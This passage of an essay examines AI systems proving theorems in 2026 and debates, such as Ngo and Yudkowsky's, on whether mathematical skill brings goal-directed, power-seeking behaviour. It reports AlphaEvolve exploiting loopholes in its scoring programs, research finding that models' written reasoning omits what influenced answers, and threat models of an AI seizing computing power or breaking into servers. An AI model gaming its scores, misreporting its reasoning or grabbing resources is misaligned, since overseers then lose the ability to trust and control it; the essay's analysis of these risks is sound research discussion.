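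Later that year Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known solution in most cases and beat it in several. They often had it evolve programs that search for a solution instead of programs that output one directly. Each program had a fixed time to search, and its score was the quality of the best solution it found.

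Like the unconscious mind in Poincaré's theory, AlphaEvolve forms a great many combinations and discards nearly all of them. But its language model was trained on a huge amount of code and mathematics, and much of what it writes is reasonable to try. This is closer to the possibility Poincaré disliked, that only promising combinations form in the first place. It also makes selection easier, because there are far fewer worthless combinations to reject than if they were formed blindly.

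AlphaEvolve filters candidates by a calculated score, whereas Poincaré filtered ideas by a feeling for beauty. Both filters can let through wrong results that meet their criterion, as Poincaré's did with false ideas that were elegant. When a scoring program had a loophole, such as a tolerance for small numerical errors, AlphaEvolve sometimes produced objects that scored well by exploiting it but did not solve the problem.

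AlphaEvolve needs a problem in which a nearly right answer gets a nearly top score, and half a proof has no such score. Even where scores exist, they can lead the search into dead ends, as they did for Lehman and Stanley's robots. AlphaEvolve's designers guard against this by keeping a varied collection of programs as well as the best ones. The outer loop only tries something, measures the result and tries again, so any forecasting has to happen inside the language model.

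### Two hours on sumsets

A language model can also work on a problem without a scoring program, by writing out its reasoning. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, Gowers (2026) describes trying the model on questions that the number theorist Mel Nathanson had asked about sumsets. The sumset of a set of whole numbers contains every sum of two of its members, including a member added to itself. For example, {0, 1, 2} has the sumset {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}, with five members, and {0, 1, 3} has the sumset {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6}, with six. The sumset of a set of k numbers has between 2k − 1 and k(k + 1)/2 members. Nathanson had proved that every size in between occurs for some set of k numbers from 0 to 2ᵏ − 1, and he asked whether smaller numbers would be enough.

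ChatGPT took 17 minutes and 5 seconds to show that they need be no larger than a constant times k². Apart from the constant, nobody can do better. If the members lie between 0 and N, their sums lie between 0 and 2N, so a set with the most possible sums needs

2N + 1 ≥ k(k + 1)/2,

which makes N at least about k²/4. For k = 20, N has to be at least 105, while Nathanson's bound allowed numbers of more than a million.

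In effect, Nathanson had built his sets from a run of evenly spaced numbers, which has few sums, and a Sidon set, in which different pairs always have different sums. His Sidon set consisted of powers of 2. The first ten powers of 2, starting from 1, reach 512, but the most compact Sidon set of ten numbers fits between 0 and 55. ChatGPT used a compact Sidon set instead. Gowers thinks this change is obvious once someone has redescribed Nathanson's argument in terms of the two parts, which Nathanson had not done. Gowers found it "very hard to say" whether ChatGPT had done so.

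Gowers then asked about sums of h numbers, for any fixed h. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had proved a bound that grows exponentially with k. In 16 minutes and 41 seconds, ChatGPT replaced k in the exponent with a power of k slightly above its square root, which Rajagopal considered a routine change to his own work. Gowers asked for a stronger bound. After another 13 minutes and 33 seconds, the model reported that a polynomial bound looked possible if a few technical statements held, and it checked them in 9 minutes and 12 seconds. The write-up took longer than the mathematics, and the total was just under two hours. Rajagopal worked out that the new bound is at most a constant times k to the power 10h³. The true value is at least of the order of kʰ.

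Rajagopal had used sets such as {0, 1, 4, 16, 64}. Among sums of four members, this set has exactly three coincidences:

1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 + 0 + 0 + 0
4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 + 0 + 0 + 0
16 + 16 + 16 + 16 = 64 + 0 + 0 + 0

Rajagopal's proof needed sets with about this many coincidences and very few others, but powers of 4 soon become enormous. ChatGPT used sets like {0, u, v, 4u, 4v}, where short sums of u and v never coincide by accident. This set has two coincidences, u + u + u + u = 4u + 0 + 0 + 0 and the same for v. The proof works with two instead of three, and in sets of this kind with more elements, the numbers can stay far smaller than powers of 4. Rajagopal had not known whether such sets existed. He called the idea "original and clever" and said he would be proud to have found it after a week or two.

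ChatGPT's construction looks like the work of someone using a variable "to be chosen later". Rajagopal's proof puts conditions on a set, and the task is to find a smaller set that meets them. But by his account, Rajagopal had asked, through Gowers, whether smaller sets of this kind exist. Gowers says his own mathematical input was zero. So although the model found the set, a person may well have supplied the subgoal of looking for it.

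### Many attempts or deeper digging

By August, after OpenAI's ten solved problems, Gowers suspected that the models do best on problems where a solver can try many ideas, none of them especially novel, until one happens to work, and that people would still do better on problems where the solver has to dig deep into a single problem. He based this partly on the reactions of experts, who were often amazed at first but decided on a closer look that someone with the right expertise and a small hint could have found the argument quite easily.

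His own conversations with a later model, GPT-5.6 Pro, supported the same conclusion. It kept proposing approaches that seemed less promising once he had thought about them. Its responses would also end with the claim that it had reduced his question to a narrower one, which he no longer found encouraging after the fifth time without progress. Reducing a question this way is backward chaining, which is only useful if the solver can tell which subproblems are easier.

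Gowers gives two reasons why models may not learn to tell good directions from bad ones. First, published proofs leave out most of the search, so they give a model few examples of directions that someone tried and dropped. Human students can't read about dead ends either, but they learn from their own. Second, a model has so much knowledge and speed that it has little need to drop bad directions early. Its methods might be extremely inefficient by human standards without anyone noticing until a problem has too many branches even for a computer.

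The argument from published proofs is the weaker of the two, because developers also train models by letting them attempt problems and rewarding correct answers. Gowers suggests changing the reward to penalise models for exploring too many dead ends or taking answers from the literature. He thinks models may have a "nose" for progress within a year or two.

Part of his evidence is now out of date. In August, nearly all of the most famous AI results were examples or counterexamples. In July, for instance, Alpöge had used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports. But djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that AI had no particular tendency to produce counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth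 of the AI results and a quarter of the results that people had obtained over the past decade. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that counterexamples also made up about a fifth of OpenAI's October release (78 of 372). Gowers himself had doubted that counterexamples were what mattered, and counting what models find can't establish how they search for it.

OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and solved 372, or 9 per cent. Leech and colleagues report that each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average. They estimate very roughly that this came to between 1 and 20 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Twenty million tokens is about 15 million words, which would take a person ten months of full working weeks to say aloud at 150 words a minute. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones,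 the model used about 32 hours of computing for every problem it solved.

That is a lot of trying, but far too little for blind search, which could take years to find even a ten-step proof, and some of the October proofs run to dozens of pages. The model must have skipped almost every branch, so it has some ability to tell which ones are promising, even if a good mathematician's is better. Gowers's contrast seems right as a matter of degree, but "trying lots of things" can describe these models only if something has already selected which things to try.

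### Routes that experts had passed over

The contrast fits less well when a model succeeds by starting where people had not thought to start. A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another, as with the primes or the set {4, 6, 9}. In 1935 Erdős proved that the sum of 1/(a log a) over all members a of a primitive set never exceeds a fixed bound. In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Szemerédi asked whether the sum can exceed 1 by only a tiny amount when all the members are very large. GPT-5.4 Pro proved in 2026, without human help, that the answer is yes. The question is number 1196 in an online list of Erdős's problems.

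The proof relies on an old function, Λ. If q is a power of a prime p, then Λ(q) is log p, and otherwise it is 0. Adding up Λ over all the divisors of n gives log n. For 12, the divisors 2 and 4 each contribute log 2 and the divisor 3 contributes log 3, for a total of log 12.

The argument can be presented as a random walk that starts at a huge number and moves from each number n to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n. These probabilities add up to 1 because of the identity above. From 12, the walk goes to 6 with probability 0.28, to 3 with probability 0.28 and to 4 with probability 0.44. Every number it reaches divides all the earlier ones, so it can hit a primitive set at most once. The chances of hitting the different members therefore add up to at most 1. With a suitable choice of starting points, the chance of hitting a large number a is very close to 1/(a log a), so the sum in the conjecture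 cannot be much more than 1.

Jared Lichtman, who had spent four years proving a related conjecture of Erdős's, was surprised by the proof's approach. Since 1935, people working on such questions had begun by translating them into probability in a particular way. This seemed so natural that they overlooked using Λ as a weight. Lichtman compared the proof to a chess opening that everybody had missed because it offended human taste. He, Tao and others later used the method to prove several other results, including a second conjecture from 1966.

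In Poincaré's theory, mathematicians use taste to select good combinations of ideas. Here the experts' shared taste seems to have kept them from considering a good combination for 90 years. A model found the proof, either because it did not share their taste or because it tried so many openings that taste did not matter. Nobody knows which explanation is right. Tao thought the proof had revealed a closer connection between two areas of mathematics than anyone had made explicit.

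Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions similarly shows that a subgoal everyone agrees on can hold up a field when it is harder than the problem. The problem asks whether an algorithm could decide if any given equation like y² = x³ − 2 has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. They could have extended that result to fractions with a certain kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers from among the fractions. Finding this formula was a sensible subgoal, which they identified by working backwards, but nobody managed it. OpenAI's model settled the problem in October with a 62-page proof that doesn't use the formula and depends on two other new theorems from the same release.

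### How the Riemann hypothesis fell

The best-documented discovery, which is also the most famous, concerns the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is about the zeros of the zeta function, the points where the function equals zero. The zeros in question all lie in a vertical strip of the plane, with real parts between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on the strip's centre line, where the real part is 1/2. Their positions control how evenly the primes are spread.

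In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its staff had asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but produced a different result as "the unintended byproduct of that original request". Mathematicians had known that at least 41.6 per cent of the zeros lie on the critical line, and according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2 per cent. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Poincaré, too, was stuck on one problem when he made progress on another on the cliffs, but Claude's result was much closer to the original problem.

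In October OpenAI's model proved the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which says that the zeros stay a fixed distance away from the edges of the strip, by showing that none has a real part above 7/8. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. If we ignore smaller factors, the theorem means that the standard estimate of this number is off by at most about 10²¹, and the full hypothesis would lower that bound to about 10¹². The number theorist Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, said nobody had imagined proving this intermediate result without proving the full hypothesis too. So nobody had planned to prove it as a step toward the full hypothesis.

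The proof is 199 pages long. Mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new concepts, but Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that this one relies on hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". This is very close to Poincaré's description of discovery, but it isn't evidence of unconscious combination, because nobody has published how the model arrived at the synthesis. OpenAI says only that this result did not come from its standard procedure, so it may have taken much more than three hours.

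On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, announced a proof of the full hypothesis that he had worked on with Claude. Alpöge writes that as a student he secretly planned to attack the problem decades later, and meanwhile tried to learn every tool that might be useful. Defenders of the first view could cite this as exploration that served a plan, but the plan gave him no method.

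The method grew out of an analogy. Mathematicians proved a counterpart of the hypothesis for finite number systems long ago, and Sergei Stepanov found a simpler argument for it. He bounded the number of solutions of an equation by constructing a polynomial that equals zero at every solution, several times over. For example, (x − 1)³(x − 2)³ is zero three times over at 1 and at 2, and its degree is 6. A polynomial of degree D that is zero m times over at each of N points must satisfy

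N × m ≤ D, so N ≤ D/m.

The higher this multiplicity m is, the better the bound. But mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, and there is no obvious way to differentiate whole numbers.

When OpenAI released its October papers, Alpöge recognised one of the arguments as Stepanov's without the multiplicity. He and Claude then found new ideas that made an old and celebrated theorem easy to prove in a simplified setting, and he looked for the corresponding situation in the real problem. They considered replacing multiplicity with chains of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested that the chain should have √X links to study the primes up to X, or a thousand links for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expects this to astonish other mathematicians, but adds, "And yet, what else could it be?"

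The timeline in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) runs from 6 October to 16 November. It overlaps and doubles back, and Alpöge speaks of "incredible confusion". He says he did not see that the problem would be solved until partway through, when he had the argument in the simplified setting. He was sure later, when they had achieved a multiplicity of 2 in the real problem. A sound forecast of success was therefore possible only after the main ideas were in place. Claude was no better at predicting the outcome beforehand. In a forecast that Mowshowitz shows, it gave such an effort a 0.05 per cent chance of succeeding within 40 days.

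Each of the three views fits part of this story. The goal was fixed from childhood, the crucial steps came from recognizing likenesses between things already known, and those steps followed a long period of learning without a route to the goal. It is hard to divide the credit between Alpöge and Claude. Alpöge says that he guided the work to the right situation and that Claude then far outpaced him. He wrote his account within days of the work rather than decades later, but part of it is second-hand, because he is not an expert in some of the mathematics Claude used and took the timeline from Claude's search of their work.

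The proof itself reveals little about the search. If published proofs hide their authors' thinking, this one hides even more, because only a computer has read it. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that every check he ran finished without errors. His guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen statements that he had not yet written out proofs for.

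### Looking inside the models

A conversation with a model leaves a complete transcript, unlike Poincaré's walks. Reasoning models also write long notes before they answer. Researchers could study these records as Schoenfeld studied his recordings, noting how often a model drops an approach and why. However, few records are available. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the proofs in OpenAI's release came with the prompts and compressed summaries of the attempts. OpenAI calls the summaries reasoning traces, a name that Leech and colleagues reject. A summary leaves out the false starts that would show how the model rules out approaches.

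Full notes would not settle the matter either, because models' notes, like people's accounts, often leave out what influenced the answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at cases in which the hint changed a model's answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's notes in about 25 per cent of these cases, and in DeepSeek R1's in about 39 per cent. Similarly, fewer than a third of Maier's participants mentioned the swinging cord that had helped them.

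Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found another case that year by tracing the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the rough size of the answer and another to work out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of carrying the one. A model's explanation of how it found a lemma could likewise describe a conventional method instead of the one it used.

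The same study found planning on a small scale. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", the model activated its internal representation of "rabbit" before it began the next line, then ended the line with that word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. This meets the standard Hanna and Ameisen set, since the planned word influenced the words leading up to it. But a line of verse is only a few words long, and the models Hanna and Ameisen studied seldom planned that far ahead.

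Even if a model plans only a short way ahead internally, it can plan further in the text it writes. It can write "suppose we prove this lemma first", follow the consequences for several pages, and drop the idea if they lead nowhere. The mathematicians whom Carlson and Bloom recorded did much the same thing aloud. This lookahead would be visible in full transcripts, but researchers would still have to show that the written forecast affected what the model did next. That is easier to test with a model than with a person, because researchers can edit the forecast and let the model continue.

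Judgement also includes choosing a direction, but in most of the well-documented cases the model worked out ideas within a direction that people had chosen or prepared. Rajagopal's proof provided the framework for the sumset bound, and Alpöge chose the simplified setting for the Riemann hypothesis. In September OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. According to Scientific American, it used an approach called forcing, which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. The clearest exception is Erdős problem 1196, where GPT-5.4 Pro took a new direction on its own. Such exceptions may be underrepresented, partly because no collaborator can describe what a model did while working alone for three hours.

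### Theories and new concepts

On the third view, the most important part of mathematics is forming concepts and theories, and in the spring of 2026 AI seemed to have done little of this. In April, David Bessis, a mathematician who had left academia to found a machine-learning company, argued in *The fall of the theorem economy* that mathematicians create value by introducing concepts but are rewarded for theorems. He concluded that AI could "destroy mathematics and barely touch it". Gowers raised a related doubt in May. He said that people in combinatorics mostly reason back from a question, but that in other fields they often start from a set of related ideas and see where it leads, which requires a sense of which observations are interesting. It wasn't obvious to him how well language models would do this.

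In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) recalls Tao saying in March that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Judging by the results since then, models can certainly make connections. The quasi-Riemann proof did so, and it includes a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes. Four other papers in the same release cite it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes of "the clever new ideas in all 372 of these papers" and expects people who understood them to do all sorts of new things with them.

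Building a theory takes more than a clever idea. In all these cases the model answered a question that people had asked, usually long before, and mainly used terms that people had defined. The work closest to theory-building came after the proof of problem 1196, when one unusual choice of weights grew into a general method. Lichtman, Tao and their colleagues did much of that work, but they also used GPT models for some of the later theorems.

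The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may change this picture. Alpöge says it contains far more mathematics than he had imagined necessary, and he expects others to simplify it enormously. Williams writes that it is too long and rough to tell yet whether it contains new ideas that mathematicians can use elsewhere. According to UCLA's *Has AI cracked a 167-year-old math mystery?*, Tao expects that digesting the proof will take time and that a human collaborator could help. If mathematicians extract a new concept from it, the theorem will have come before the understanding, as it did with Erdős's random colourings.

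In August Gowers had said he would accept that models had cleared the hurdle if one produced a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 bound for the cap-set problem, by a method that seemed natural in hindsight. The problem is to find how many points of a grid with three positions in each direction someone can choose without taking three in a line. The method mathematicians used to prove the bound was unlike anything he had thought of trying, and a flurry of further work followed as people learned what it could do. Alpöge's remark about the chain of √X links describes a surprise of that sort. Whether the rest of the proof passes his test depends on what people can do with it once they have read it.

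## What the human record implies for AI

The dispute over whether an AI could do great mathematics without goals for the outside world predates AI's mathematical results. Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about it in September 2021, in an online chat that Soares moderated, when their main example of a language model was GPT-3. Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's model of intelligence ruled out AIs that "make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing us all".

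Ngo imagined training an AI to prove whatever theorems it was given, perhaps by pitting it against another system that set the problems. His intuition was that such a prover could become far better than any human and still have no goals about the real world. He saw GPT-3 as some evidence for this, because it could do a range of reasoning tasks without behaving much like an agent.

Yudkowsky replied that Ngo's estimate had a predictable bias. Someone who doesn't know what proving theorems requires will imagine that it is more separate from other abilities than it is. People prove theorems by reusing the reasoning they apply to stone tools and to one another, so a machine that learned to prove theorems might come close to learning those other things too. Similarly, he argued, nobody could build a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. The system might never drive a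 blue car, but it could if something directed it to.

Ngo answered that there is also an opposite bias, because people who don't know how different abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be too quick to assume that any being that sees can also hear. Both biases are real, but we can't infer from either how much proving theorems has in common with running a company.

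### What Yudkowsky allowed

They were closer on theorem proving than this suggests. Yudkowsky imagined aliens offering to save the world in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a claim about whole numbers that he took to be only a little beyond human reach. He would try to build a "shallow mind" that memorised vast numbers of proof patterns by playing against itself and made up for its lack of deep understanding with long searches. He was not sure this would work, but nothing in his model ruled it out. Later he said that a superhuman but non-agentic prover of formal theorems would plausibly be much easier to build than the other systems they were discussing. It would need an outer program to direct the search, as in AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that taught itself chess and Go, but that program might not need to reflect on itself.

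Ngo wanted more than this. He imagined a machine that understands mathematics more deeply than people do but perhaps understands nothing else. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether deep understanding could be limited to mathematics, and about what training would produce in practice. Yudkowsky stressed that his claim was about what methods like those of 2021 would likely produce first, and much less about what is possible in principle. He expected any sufficiently superhuman skill learned that way to generalise to taking over the world, though theorem proving would plausibly have to reach a higher level than other skills before it did.

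He thought science was much more dangerous to automate than mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientist's results. A scientist also has to model the real world in order to form hypotheses about it, and has to design experiments, which means choosing actions for what their consequences will reveal.

Mathematicians also run a kind of experiment when they work through examples to see whether a method suits a problem, which weakens the contrast with science. But their experiments are calculations, so designing one requires no knowledge of laboratories, suppliers or colleagues. Yudkowsky suspected that mathematics might be inseparable from inferring hidden causes from observations, which scientists do all the time. If so, an AI could pick up some science by learning to prove theorems.

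### Putting the Riemann hypothesis in place of cancer

The exchange prompted a post called *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, which presents a partly fictionalised conversation with the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth's character imagines someone asking for a plan to cure cancer from an AI that supplies plans but takes no actions. Curing cancer is hard, so most plans that would work involve gathering resources and overcoming obstacles, and most ways of gathering enough resources are bad for people. On this argument, the danger comes from the difficulty of the search for a plan, so it would remain even if the AI were well-behaved.

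Ngo replied in the comments by suggesting that "cure cancer" be replaced throughout the post with other tasks. With "win a chess game against a grandmaster", the argument clearly fails, since chess programs do this without seizing anything. He guessed that it also fails with "solve the Riemann hypothesis", but was willing to concede that it works with "take over the galaxy". The argument has the same structure each time, so we can't use that structure to determine which tasks are dangerous. Its defenders have to explain why curing cancer is one of them.

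One commenter proposed that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. On this view, a safe system could probably solve the Riemann hypothesis, which is hard but isolated. Another commenter doubted that the isolation would last, and argued that a person ordered to become the best at chess would buy a copy of Stockfish instead of practising. Likewise, a clever enough system would start by acquiring resources instead of attacking the Riemann hypothesis directly, unless the problem was already easy.

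Ngo replied that a highly agentic AI would probably misbehave on almost any task, so its misbehaviour on one of them tells us very little. He wanted to know how agentic the first AI able to do the task would be. He compared AI with evolution. Humans took over the world without first solving the Riemann hypothesis, because human intelligence, though general, is much better suited to building civilisations than to mathematics. An AI could be better suited to mathematics. Another commenter pointed out that humans might have been slow to solve the hypothesis only because they weren't very interested, but the comparison still shows that an intelligent species can acquire these abilities thousands of years apart.

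### What the proof of 2026 settles

Ngo's guess has held up so far, and Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, finds hope in how Alpöge and Claude produced their proof. Superhuman research arrived before AI could act with broad autonomy in the world. Snider describes Claude as a mathematician that people can leave unsupervised on a computer for weeks, and points out that it did not try to break into Harvard's mathematics department to look for someone else's solution. An AI like that might also help make AI safe. Snider does not credit anyone with planning this order of events, because the companies were training their models for broad autonomy at the same time.

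This counts against the idea that only a system that grabs power could solve a problem as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, but it is only one project. Snider infers that nothing went wrong from the lack of news reports of such an incident, and nobody has published a study of what the model was computing while it worked. Alpöge also guided the work, so the model did not prove the theorem alone.

Claude was not the mind Ngo had imagined either, because it understood more than mathematics. Anthropic reports that in August the unreleased model offered to write up its result on the zeros as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. A machine that understood only mathematics would not know what a paper or a number theorist was. Claude also differs from Yudkowsky's shallow mind, since nobody made it by having a theorem prover play against itself. The proof therefore leaves open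 whether a system could understand mathematics deeply and know nothing else.

Others drew the opposite lesson from the same event. Häggström (2026) argues in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that mathematical ability has much in common with the ability to do AI research, so the best AIs may be able to start improving themselves within months. When people said the hypothesis must have been easier than everyone thought, Soares replied that radically more efficient AI algorithms might turn out to be "easier than expected" too. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods should generalise to anything developers can definitely test, including making better AI. Williams, however, says the skill may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming, so models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

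Häggström and Yudkowsky are mainly talking about what AI will soon be able to do, and Snider about what it tends to do, so they could all be right. The proof is strong evidence of fast progress and weak evidence that great skill in mathematics can come without an urge to act on the world.

### From human minds to artificial ones

Even if mathematicians plan their way to theorems, an AI may not have to. People may need to plan only because of human limits. Someone who can test a handful of ideas a day has to choose them carefully, whereas a computer can sometimes replace foresight with fixed rules, as Wang's program did, or with trial and error, as AlphaEvolve does.

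Part of the inference from human mathematicians to AI holds, because part of the reason for planning isn't specific to humans. Lemmas make a long search far shorter, whoever or whatever is searching. We should therefore expect any system that finds long proofs to use lemmas, but this gives no reason to expect it to have goals of any other kind.

Atiyah and others explored without a target, which shows that a particular mathematical discovery need not come from a plan. But these mathematicians were all able to plan, as they did when they caught trains, supervised students and applied for jobs. The record contains nobody who did important mathematics without that ability, so it leaves open whether an AI that lacked it could make the same discoveries.

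People who want an AI to prove things want it to solve particular problems rather than wander. A field can benefit from having a thousand people explore if one of them finds a missing concept, but a company that gives its model 4,000 stated problems wants those problems solved. An AI that did wander would not automatically be safer. If it pursued whatever it was making progress in learning, it would choose its own subjects, and it could have a use for more computers to learn faster.

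Perhaps neither inference works, because people do mathematics with minds that evolved for other purposes. Ngo and Yudkowsky drew different conclusions from this fact. In Ngo's summary of Yudkowsky's position, if brains that evolved to hunt on the savannah can quickly learn mathematics, then AIs trained to do mathematics might quickly learn a range of other skills. Ngo argued that evolution adapted our brains very little for mathematics or science and a great deal for competing with other people. A machine built for mathematics might therefore surpass us at it while being much less agentic, as happened in chess.

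An ability that transfers in one direction need not transfer in the other. Hunters had to deal with weather, prey, rivals and relatives, so they needed flexible minds, and flexible minds can also learn geometry. Training a program only on theorems puts no comparable pressure on it to become good at dealing with rivals. In his own comment on the summary, Yudkowsky wrote that even chipping stone tools is connected to taking over the world "if you happen to learn how to chip handaxes in ...". So to judge whether a system's ability would transfer, we would need to know how generally it learned mathematics.

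According to Ngo, one reason people learn so generally is that genes carry too little information to pass on what parents know, so children have to work it out again. Developers can copy a trained network with everything it has learned, so AI is not under the same pressure to learn generally.

I think the human evidence is still useful, but there is less of it than the number of memoirs suggests. Every mathematician who has described their work had a human brain. Their accounts can tell us how people differ in using it, but they are a single case when we ask which mental abilities mathematics requires. Language models are not a fully independent second case, because they learned from human writing, which includes business plans, detective stories and instructions for getting round obstacles as well as proofs. If a model can both do mathematics and plan, that may be because people can do both,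 even if neither ability requires the other.

### Obstacles that nobody can list beforehand

A better argument starts from what the task requires. In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, Barnett and Gillen (2024) ask what an AI would need to carry out large projects in new science, such as the Manhattan Project, the development of quantum mechanics and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They wrote the paper at MIRI but speak only for themselves.

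They argue that such projects can be specified only by their results. Nobody can list the steps to a discovery that hasn't been made, the way a recipe lists the steps for baking a cake. The obstacles are also new and varied, so the AI cannot have memorised a response to each. It has to recognise which actions lead to success and work out a strategy when it meets an obstacle.

Suppose obstacles can differ in ten respects, each of which can take four forms. There are then 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible obstacles. If a project meets only 50 of them, preparing a separate strategy for every possible obstacle would take about 21,000 times as much work as dealing with the 50 when they arise. Training that rewards success should therefore tend to produce systems that work out what to do as they go.

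Barnett and Gillen also give a formal definition of a goal that concerns only outcomes:

MI(a; g | s) ≤ ε

Here a is the AI's early actions, s is the later state of things, and g is whether the goal has been achieved. MI is mutual information, which measures how much you learn about one thing by learning another, and ε is a small number. The condition is that once you know how things turned out, finding out what the AI did early on tells you almost nothing more about whether it succeeded.

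The goal of a valid proof meets this condition, since a proof is valid however its author found it. A rule such as "always act kindly" does not, because keeping it depends on how someone acts along the way. A task can combine both, as in "prove this theorem using only the computers we have given you". Barnett and Gillen do not rule out such constraints, but they argue that simple ones leave loopholes that a system searching hard for a way to succeed will tend to find. For instance, a ban on false statements still permits misleading true ones.

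Barnett and Gillen's argument describes Wiles well, but Fermat's Last Theorem now seems a different kind of problem from the Manhattan Project. Building a bomb meant dealing with suppliers, staff and materials, while the obstacles to a proof can all be mathematical. Barnett and Gillen do mention that an AI may have to explain very complicated results to people, which is not a mathematical obstacle. Alpöge and Claude postponed it by giving the proof to a proof checker.

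Barnett and Gillen could reply that the 2026 proof confirms the relevant part of their argument, because something kept working towards a proof through a long series of new difficulties. Their prediction of catastrophe also depends on the claim that present training methods give AIs goals their makers did not intend, and a successful proof does not test that claim.

The argument depends heavily on the premise that if an AI has overcome a hundred obstacles, it can probably overcome another of roughly the same kind. It is unclear whether a shortage of computing power is the same kind of obstacle as a missing lemma.

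### Planning on the spot or learned habits

In an unfinished dialogue, *Context-dependent consequentialism*, Gillen and Matt MacDermott agree that an AI able to complete a six-month research project the way people do must set objectives, break them into smaller ones and revise its plans. MacDermott asks whether it could be a machine for carrying out research projects rather than one for getting the world into a certain state. The first kind of AI might know how to break into a server and use its processors but see no reason to do so.

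MacDermott thinks an AI that learns from records of human work could acquire many useful habits and become skilled at combining them. This would look like planning toward outcomes within research, but the system might not plan at all outside it. He distinguishes how widely a system's knowledge extends from how widely it plans. For example, a system could choose its chess moves by looking ahead and its jokes by repeating ones it has heard.

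Gillen describes a spectrum from programs that repeat a memorised sequence of actions to programs that choose every action by working back from the desired result. He argues that research pushes a system towards planning because researchers constantly have to notice that they lack something, work out where to get it, get it and use it. He thinks an AI that has practised this in thousands of situations will do the same when it lacks computing power. He claims that in any really new six-month project he could find more than ten steps that are less like the AI's training than getting extra processors would be. MacDermott admitted that he had no refutation.

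He had reasons to expect gaps. Some language models could name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, could not name her son. If a model's knowledge is that lopsided, its planning may be lopsided too, even after it is trained to plan. Gillen replied that particular facts may be hard to retrieve, but the routine of looking for whatever is missing would be available everywhere.

The calculation about obstacles can support either of them. If someone can deal with each of the ten respects separately, they need only 40 habits, four for each respect, to handle all 1,048,576 obstacles. A system with those habits could then seem to be planning when it got past obstacles it had never met. If the respects interact, so that the right response to one depends on the other nine, 40 habits will not be enough. Professional mathematicians have thousands of practised moves, and most research problems probably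 contain some difficulties that can be handled separately and some that interact.

MacDermott also imagines training an AI to favour one researcher's style. He expects that it would then overlook some good strategies because they would not occur to it. Gillen expects that after six months the AI would notice that it rarely had certain kinds of idea, and would practise having them. The human record supports MacDermott on this point, because people do not easily correct a habit they have not noticed. Experts on primitive sets could plan, yet they overlooked the weighting that GPT-5.4 Pro used.

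That is less reassuring about computing power, because the need for it is easier to notice. Thinking of the weighting took an unusual idea, but a program that runs out of memory gets an error message. Any habit that keeps an AI from seizing more computing power therefore has to hold even when the AI has noticed that it needs more. Gillen accepts that training can produce a simple reflex that bypasses planning, such as printing "blah" whenever that word appears in a request, but he expects planning to often override more complicated habits that get in its way.

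### Having a goal and accepting one

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares claims that an AI able to do long and difficult work will want things in the behaviourist sense. This claim does not depend on how the AI works inside.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that Soares was conflating two kinds of wanting. Suppose a system is good at answering "Which action would maximise X?" We can test whether it wants X by asking it how to maximise Y. If it answers that just as well, it may only be good at working out which actions lead to which outcomes.

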